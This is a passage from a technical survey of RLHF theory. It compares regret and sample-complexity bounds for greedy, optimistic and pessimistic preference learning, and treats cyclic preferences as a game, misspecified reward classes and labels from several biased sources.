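| 3 | 5,600 | Optimistic | Greedy |
| 10 | 7 billion | Optimistic | Optimistic |

The bounds cross at η of about 1.4 for d = 10 and 4.0 for d = 4,096. With GPT-3's 12,288 features, the crossing point rises only to 4.5, because the greedy bound grows exponentially in η.

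Some of the exponential growth in η reflects actual losses, for the same reason that online DPO fails in Xie and colleagues' example. Suppose response A has reward 1, response B has reward 0, and the reference policy gives A with probability e^(−η/2). A learner that starts with equal reward estimates for the two responses loses about 0.5 per round until A appears in a comparison. This takes about 74 rounds on average for η = 10 and 36 billion for η = 50. BT-UCB would compare A with B in the first round.

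The width of the reward interval makes the exponent larger. If rewards lie between 0 and R_max, exp(ηR) lies between 1 and e^(ηR_max), so a candidate policy can differ from the reference by a factor of e^(ηR_max) and from another candidate by e^(2ηR_max). Converting errors in win probabilities into errors in reward adds a factor of order e^(2R_max), which is part of the constant when R_max = 1. The regret bound becomes

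η·e^(2(η+1)R_max)·log T·log(NT/δ),

up to a constant. With η = 1 and R_max = 5, the exponential factor is already 485 million.

Language-model training often uses weaker penalties, such as η = 10 in the SE-POPO experiments and 50 or more for InstructGPT. Even with R_max = 1, e^(2η) is 485 million at η = 10 and about 3 × 10⁴³ at η = 50. The greedy bound therefore gives no useful guarantee for any realistic number of comparisons. BT-UCB's bound has no exponential factor in η, but the algorithm has to search for the most uncertain response, which is impractical for text.

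The proof uses the worst-case ratio in every round, so it may overstate the regret after the early rounds. Once every new estimate is within 1/η of the true reward at all responses, the probabilities that any two later policies assign to a response differ by a factor of at most e⁴, as in the second stage of two-stage sampling. Averaging only over those later rounds would give additional regret of order η·log T·log(NT/δ). The exponential part of the regret is then confined to the initial phase, which is presumably shorter when the reference policy already gives good responses fairly often.

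### What the simulations compare

Wu and colleagues simulated the Bradley-Terry setting with six responses and a new random prompt in each round. Prompts and responses were vectors of five numbers between 0 and 1, and the reward was xᵀWa for a random matrix W. They set η = 1 and compared the greedy learner with two optimistic learners, which multiplied the uncertainty by 0.3 and 0.5 respectively. Over five runs, all three had similar regret curves, though the greedy learner's was slightly higher in later rounds. The greedy learner also converged for η = 2 and η = 3. These rewards average about 3, so unless Wu and colleagues rescaled them, they fall outside the interval that the theorem assumes.

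Wang and colleagues varied the penalty much more widely, but used direct rewards instead of comparisons. Their problem had three prompts, three responses and five candidate reward functions. They ran greedy sampling and KL-UCB for 5,000 rounds with 10 random seeds at each of ten values of η from 0.5 to 2,000. Greedy sampling had substantially lower regret for small and moderate η. For large η, it could keep sampling poor responses, and KL-UCB eventually did better.

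Optimism does slightly better than greedy sampling in the first simulation at η = 1, while greedy sampling does clearly better in the second at small η. The size of the confidence margin may explain the difference. Wang and colleagues define KL-UCB with a multiplier of √(16·log(2NT/δ)) on the uncertainty, which is about 15 for their problem with δ = 0.05. If they used this value in the simulation, their multiplier was 30 to 50 times as large as those of Wu and colleagues, and the optimistic learner may have explored far more than necessary. Neither simulation tests greedy learning from comparisons when the penalty is weak.

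### Scoring only the top response

Developers sometimes use a reward model only to select the best of several responses. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) therefore measures the reward lost by choosing the response with the highest fitted reward, and does not count losses on the responses shown to raters. The learner still collects comparisons by sampling from its Gibbs policy, but here it draws both responses from that policy.

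Kang proves that the total expected loss of these top choices stays bounded however many rounds follow. On fixed data from π_ref, the expected loss falls exponentially with n, so reducing it to ε takes on the order of log(1/ε) comparisons.

A finite class shows why this is possible. Suppose a wrong candidate's win probabilities differ from the true ones by a root-mean-square amount q on pairs from π_ref. This candidate fits n labels at least as well as the truth with probability at most e^(−nq²/2), by the earlier argument with the square root of the likelihood ratio. With q = 0.1 and a million wrong candidates, the probability that any of them fits at least as well as the truth after 5,000 comparisons is at most about 1 in 70,000. Online, probabilities that fall exponentially have a finite sum over all rounds, so the expected number of wrong top choices is finite. This is consistent with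 the 1/ε² lower bound for plain reward, because the hard problems used to prove that bound have reward gaps that shrink with ε.

For infinite classes, Kang needs two separation and regularity conditions in addition to realisability:

- The reward class is compact, and each reward function is continuous in the response.
- There is a fixed gap Δ > 0 such that, under every reward function in the class and for almost every prompt, the best response leads all others by at least Δ.

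The second condition is very restrictive because it requires any two reward functions that differ by less than Δ/2 everywhere to agree on the best response to almost every prompt. In the usual linear class with bounded weights, a series of steps that small connects any two functions, so all of them would have to agree on the best responses and there would be nothing to learn. The same holds for a neural network whose weights can vary continuously within fixed bounds. The condition suits finite classes and others made up of clearly separated candidates.

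The bound on the total loss also depends heavily on η. If rewards stay within B of their average under π_ref, the proof's constant for pairwise comparisons contains a factor of e^(8ηB). With B = 1, this factor is about 3,000 for η = 1 and 6 × 10³⁴ for η = 10. The total loss stays bounded as T grows, but at η = 10 the bound is far too large to be useful.

Kang's simulations use the linear setting of Wu and colleagues with a fixed set of 20,000 prompts. Kang searched random problems for one in which the best response led all others by at least 0.2 at every prompt, and the 47th was the first to qualify. Its smallest lead was 0.27 and its average lead was 1.90. Kang did 50 online runs of 200 rounds for each of η = 1, 2 and 3, and the average loss of the top choice was close to zero well before round 100. Kang acknowledges that the fitted class still violates the gap condition, because it includes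 a reward function that scores all responses equally.

For fixed data, Kang averaged the loss over 200 datasets with up to 1,000 comparisons each. An exponential curve explained 87.5% of the variation in the logarithm of the loss, compared with 65.6% for a curve proportional to 1/n. Part of the better fit may come from the exponential curve having two adjustable parameters instead of one.

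## When preferences do not follow the Bradley-Terry model

Suppose raters compare three responses, A, B and C, to one prompt. A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each 70% of the time. No reward function fits these preferences, because A would need a higher reward than B, B than C, and C than A. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 70% win rate corresponds to a reward difference of log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The three differences around the cycle would have to add up to zero, but they add up to 2.54.

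As data accumulate, the maximum-likelihood estimate still converges to the reward function whose predicted label probabilities are closest to the true ones, in KL divergence averaged over the compared pairs. If raters compare the three pairs equally often, each response wins half of its comparisons, so the best fit gives all three the same reward and predicts 50% for every pair. The usual 95% interval for A's lead over B narrows around zero as data are added, and is about 0 ± 0.06 after 10,000 comparisons, even though A's actual win rate against B corresponds to a lead of 0.85.

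The best fit also depends on how often each pair is compared. If 45% of the comparisons are between A and B, 45% between B and C, and only 10% between C and A, the estimate puts A 0.44 above B and B 0.44 above C. It therefore predicts that A beats C 71% of the time, although C beats A 70% of the time.

The proof of the error bound for linear rewards fails here because it needs weights under which the label noise has mean zero on every pair. In the cycle with equal comparisons, the best fit is wrong by 0.2 on each pair, always in the same direction. The radius of the confidence set accounts only for random noise, so the set shrinks around the best fit whether or not a true reward exists. If none exists, the set's lower and upper ends are not valid bounds, and the guarantees for pessimism and optimism no longer hold.

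Preferences can deviate from a learner's Bradley-Terry model when they are cyclic, when the reward class omits the true reward, or when some labels come from unreliable sources, and these cases need different remedies.

### Cyclic preferences as a game

Majority preferences can form a cycle even if every rater is consistent. If three equally large groups rank the responses A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then two groups prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

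*Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that people's choices can be cyclic, and notes that fitted Bradley-Terry models predict only about 70% of labels correctly. The low accuracy is weaker evidence against the Bradley-Terry model, because rater noise alone could explain it. Sun and colleagues calculate that if the rewards of responses to a prompt are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, raters who follow the Bradley-Terry model prefer the better response in only 67.5% of pairs, so even a perfect reward model would predict no more than 67.5% of labels correctly.

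The general preference model drops the reward and works with the win probability P(x,a,b) directly. The only restriction is that P(x,a,b) and P(x,b,a) add up to 1. Since there may be no best response, Ye and colleagues look for a policy that no other policy beats. They define a game between two policies with the value

J(π,π′) = E[P(x,a,b)] − (1/η)·E[KL(π ‖ π_ref)] + (1/η)·E[KL(π′ ‖ π_ref)],

where a comes from π and b from π′. The first player maximises J and the second minimises it. Against a fixed opponent, a response's average win rate acts as its reward, so the best reply is a Gibbs policy. The game has a unique Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies from which neither player gains by deviating. Both players use the same policy π\*, which satisfies

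π\*(a|x) ∝ π_ref(a|x)·exp(η·[win rate of a against π\*]).

In the cycle, a uniform reference policy leads to a uniform equilibrium. If the reference policy is instead 80% A, 10% B and 10% C, the equilibrium for η = 10 is 58% A, 8% B and 34% C. C gains because it beats A, which the reference policy favours.

The suboptimality of π is 1/2 minus its value against its worst-case opponent. When the penalty is weak, an ε-optimal policy wins at least a fraction 1/2 − ε of comparisons against any opponent. The reward fitted to the uneven data above does not guarantee this. With η = 10 and a uniform reference policy, its Gibbs policy gives A 99% of the time and loses about 70% of comparisons to an opponent that always gives C.

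Even if the Bradley-Terry model holds, the equilibrium generally differs from the Gibbs policy for R, because the payoff is a win rate. Ye and colleagues point out that if the payoff were the log-odds of winning, the game would split into two ordinary reward problems.

### Optimism and pessimism in the game

On fixed data, Ye and colleagues use the same kind of pessimism as FREEHAND, with a confidence set of preference functions. They score each policy by its lowest value over this set and over all opponents. For N candidate functions, the best-scoring policy has suboptimality of at most

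4·√(2·C·log(N/δ)/n),

so the method needs on the order of 1/ε² comparisons. With C = 10, a million candidates, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, this is about 540,000. As with POPO, the bound has no factor 1/γ, but the exponential can return through the coverage coefficient C. When the preferences come from linear Bradley-Terry rewards of size at most B, Ye and colleagues' bound on the corresponding uncertainty contains a factor 1 + e^B.

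C is also harder to keep small than single-policy coverage for rewards, because the data must cover the equilibrium policy paired with every possible opponent. Under Bradley-Terry, comparisons of X with Y and of Y with Z also determine the win rate of X against Z. In the general model, they give no information about that win rate unless the model class links all three.

Ye and colleagues doubt that real datasets meet this condition. They cite training runs in which the average ratio between the new policy's probabilities and the reference policy's exceeded e²⁵, or about 70 billion, so they turn to online learning. As in Xiong and colleagues' method for rewards, a main agent plays the equilibrium for the current estimate, and an enhancer picks the policy whose win rate against the main agent is most uncertain. The method again uses on the order of 1/ε² comparisons in total, and Wu and colleagues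 read this result as implying √T regret.

Experiments support parts of this approach. Ye and colleagues trained a Bradley-Terry reward model and a pairwise preference model from the same starting point on the same data. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the reward model was 87.8% accurate on reasoning comparisons and the preference model was 94.8% accurate. Their accuracies differed by less than 2 points in each of the other three categories. The preference model reads both responses together, which may help on mathematics and code even if nobody's preferences are cyclic.

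In a separate test, three rounds of online training raised the AlpacaEval 2 score to 17.7. With fixed data, the same type of policy training scored 9.4 and DPO, which assumes Bradley-Terry, scored 9.3. The gain therefore seems to come mostly from collecting new comparisons.

### Faster rates for the game

Wu and colleagues use greedy sampling in the game, playing the equilibrium computed from the plain estimate. As with rewards between 0 and 1, every candidate equilibrium stays within a factor of e^η of the reference policy. They prove a regret bound of order e^η·d_E·log(NT/δ), where the eluder dimension d_E is now measured in win probabilities, and an offline sample complexity of order 1/ε.

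*Beyond Pessimism* (Zhang, Chen and Jiang, 2026) also uses the equilibrium for the plain estimate on fixed data, but its bound has no e^η.

1. Against a fixed opponent, a policy loses exactly 1/η times its KL divergence from the best reply, as in the reward problem.
2. If the exponents of two Gibbs policies differ by at most z, their KL divergence is at most z²/2. The exponents are η times the average payoffs, so an error e in those payoffs costs at most ηe²/2.
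3. The opponent's policy is also an estimate, but one player's gain is the other's loss, so part of the error cancels. The remaining error e is the largest one in any response's average payoff against the true equilibrium policy. The probabilities in the two learned policies differ from the true ones by at most 2ηe in total.

Together these steps bound the loss by a constant times (η + η³)·E[e²]. Since squared errors fall as 1/n, the number of comparisons needed is of order (η + η³)·C_uni·log(N/δ)/ε. For η = 10, η + η³ is 1,010 and e^η is about 22,000. For η = 50, η + η³ is about 125,000 and e^η is about 5 × 10²¹.

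The coefficient C_uni measures how well the data cover the true equilibrium policy paired with any response. Like the coverage coefficient in two-stage sampling, it can be extremely large for free text, possibly as large as the exponential factor it replaces. Wu and colleagues had already reported a 1/ε rate for the preference game, although Zhang and colleagues describe their later result as the first fast offline rate without pessimism for such games. The later result improves the dependence on η and covers games with other payoffs.

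Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, restrict the preference function enough to learn it from features of single responses. With the logistic function, their model is

P(x,a,b) = σ(φ(x,a)ᵀ·Θ·φ(x,b)),

where Θ is an unknown matrix with Θᵀ = −Θ. Two features are enough for the cycle. Represent A, B and C by unit vectors 120 degrees apart, and let the off-diagonal entries of Θ be 0.98 and −0.98. Each response then beats the next 70% of the time. Linear Bradley-Terry rewards are also a special case if one feature is constant.

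For a KL penalty and the logistic function, their main theorem bounds the loss of the equilibrium policy for any estimate Θ̂ by

(1/4)·(η/2 + 1)·E[‖(Θ̂ − Θ)φ‖²],

where the average is over the learned policy's own responses. With η = 10 and a typical error of 0.1, the loss is at most 0.015. Lee and colleagues prove a similar bound for every strongly convex penalty, so the fast rate in the game is not specific to KL.

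| Result | Setting | Method | Bound, without most logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | Offline | Pessimism | C·log N/ε² comparisons |
| Ye and colleagues | Online | Uncertain opponent | d_E²·log N/ε² comparisons |
| Wu and colleagues | Online | Greedy | Regret e^η·d_E·log(NT) |
| Zhang and colleagues | Offline | Greedy | (η + η³)·C_uni·log N/ε comparisons |
| Lee and colleagues | Online | Greedy | Regret η·d⁴·(log T)²/C_min |

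In the last row, C_min measures how well the features of the available responses cover all directions. For d = 10, d⁴ is 10,000. Lee and colleagues also analyse a method that explores first and then commits to one policy. Its bound depends on the rank of Θ instead of d⁴, but its regret grows as √T.

All five results still assume that the true preference function belongs to the class. This assumption is easier to satisfy under the general model, but the learner must then find an equilibrium, which is harder than maximising a reward. Zhang and colleagues approximate the equilibrium by self-play, in which two policies repeatedly adjust to each other under the estimated payoffs. After T updates, the approximation adds an error of at most 24η/√(T + 1). The updates need no labels, but guaranteeing an added error of at most 0.01 with η = 1 requires almost 6 million of them.

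### A reward class that omits the true reward

Even when preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, the learner may assume the wrong class of reward functions. Suppose a short, a medium and a long response have rewards 0, 1 and 0, and the learner assumes that reward is proportional to length, with lengths 0, 1 and 2. If raters compare only the short and medium responses, the estimated rewards approach 0, 1 and 2. After 10,000 comparisons, the 95% interval for the long response is about 2 ± 0.09. A pessimistic learner therefore chooses the long response and receives a reward of 0 instead of 1. The coverage norm does not reveal this error, because the data cover the only direction in the class.

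Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, measure the gap by ζ, the smallest error that some function in the class achieves at every prompt and response. They add ζ to the confidence margin of KL-UCB and prove regret of order

η·(d_E·log(NT/δ) + T·ζ²).

The first term is the earlier bound for KL-UCB, and the second grows linearly in T. Ignoring constants, the second term with η = 10 and ζ = 0.05 is 250 after 10,000 rounds, or 0.025 per round, and more data does not reduce that average.

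The square follows from the exact formula for the loss under a KL penalty. A reward function that is wrong by at most ζ everywhere has an error variance of at most ζ², so its Gibbs policy loses at most ηζ²/2. This is 0.0125 in the example. Without the penalty, the same function could lead the learner to a response that is worse by 2ζ, or 0.1. A strong penalty keeps the loss from small misspecification low, but it also limits how far the policy can improve on the reference.

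The theorem assumes that the learner sees noisy rewards and knows ζ. If ζ is unknown, Hong and colleagues suggest running the algorithm with a range of candidate values. They leave preference feedback to future work. The length example shows why extending the result to preferences matters. The class contains a flat reward function that is within 0.5 of the truth everywhere, up to an added constant, but the estimate from comparisons is wrong by 2 for the long response.

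### Labels from several imperfect sources

Raters, domain experts and automated judges may each deviate from the preferences that a developer wants to learn. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, study an online learner that compares its trajectory with one from a fixed reference policy and receives a label from each of M sources. Ideal labels would follow a true reward. Each source's label probabilities deviate from the ideal ones by at most ω in total over T rounds. Shi and colleagues measure regret in win rates against the reference policy.

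Their algorithm achieves regret of order √(T/M) + ω, up to logarithms and factors that depend on the size of the problem. They also prove that no method can do better than the larger of the two terms. With T = 10,000 and M = 4 sources, the first term is 50. Increasing M to 16 would halve it, but extra sources do not reduce ω, because averaging reduces independent noise but not shared bias.

Treating all labels as unbiased can lead to much higher regret. Shi and colleagues construct a problem on which a standard optimistic method, with equal weights and margins that allow only for noise, has regret of at least order min{ω√T, T}. With T = 10,000 and ω = 10, an average deviation of 0.1 percentage points per label, this is 1,000, compared with 60 for their algorithm. With ω = 100, the lower bound reaches T, so the loss per round never shrinks. The bias shifts the estimate, so the true comparison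 function can fall outside the confidence set, and the method keeps choosing policies that the biased estimate favours.

The remedy is to give less weight to labels on pairs the learner is very uncertain about. A biased label does the most damage on these pairs because there are few other labels to offset it.

The budget ω suits biases that fade or affect few rounds. If raters favour long answers and this shifts the probability of every label by 2 percentage points, ω is 0.02·T, and the lower bound for every method grows in proportion to T. Reweighting the sources cannot recover a preference that they all misreport in the same way.

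### Bradley-Terry as a way to rank responses

Sun and colleagues defend Bradley-Terry by arguing that choosing the best of several responses requires only ranking them correctly, so any increasing transformation of the true reward leads to the same choice. They assume that a true reward exists and that the probability of raters preferring the better response is an increasing function, of any form, of its lead in reward.

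When the Bradley-Terry model fits a separate reward for each response, the maximum-likelihood estimate matches each response's predicted number of wins to its actual number. If raters compare all pairs equally often, the estimate therefore ranks responses by their number of wins. This ranking is correct with enough comparisons if win rates increase with the difference in true reward, even if the logistic formula is wrong. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, all at the same rate, the estimate gives all three responses the same reward.

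Sun and colleagues' own theorem is narrower. It guarantees mostly correct rankings if the model agrees with a fraction 1 − δε of the labels, where δ is below 1 and ε is below 0.15. Agreement must therefore exceed 85%, and guaranteeing that 90% of pairs are in the right order requires agreement above 99.9%. In their calculations with normally distributed rewards, even the most reliable raters prefer the better response in only 84.3% of pairs, so a model that ranked every pair correctly would not meet the condition.

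Ranking responses correctly is also not enough for the KL-regularised objective. Doubling all rewards preserves every ranking but has the same effect on the Gibbs policy as doubling η. For two responses with rewards 0.8 and 0.3, a reference policy that gives them equal probability, and η = 1, doubling the rewards raises the probability of the better response from 62% to 73%.

For confidence bounds to hold, the estimated rewards must have the right scale as well as the right order. Suppose that raters follow Bradley-Terry in 90% of comparisons and answer at random in the rest. A response whose reward is 5 points above a baseline's then wins 94.4% of comparisons instead of 99.3%, and its estimated lead approaches 2.8. The estimate for a response 5 points below the baseline approaches −2.8. The order is correct, but with enough labels the upper bound for the better response falls below its true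 reward, and the lower bound for the worse one rises above its true reward.
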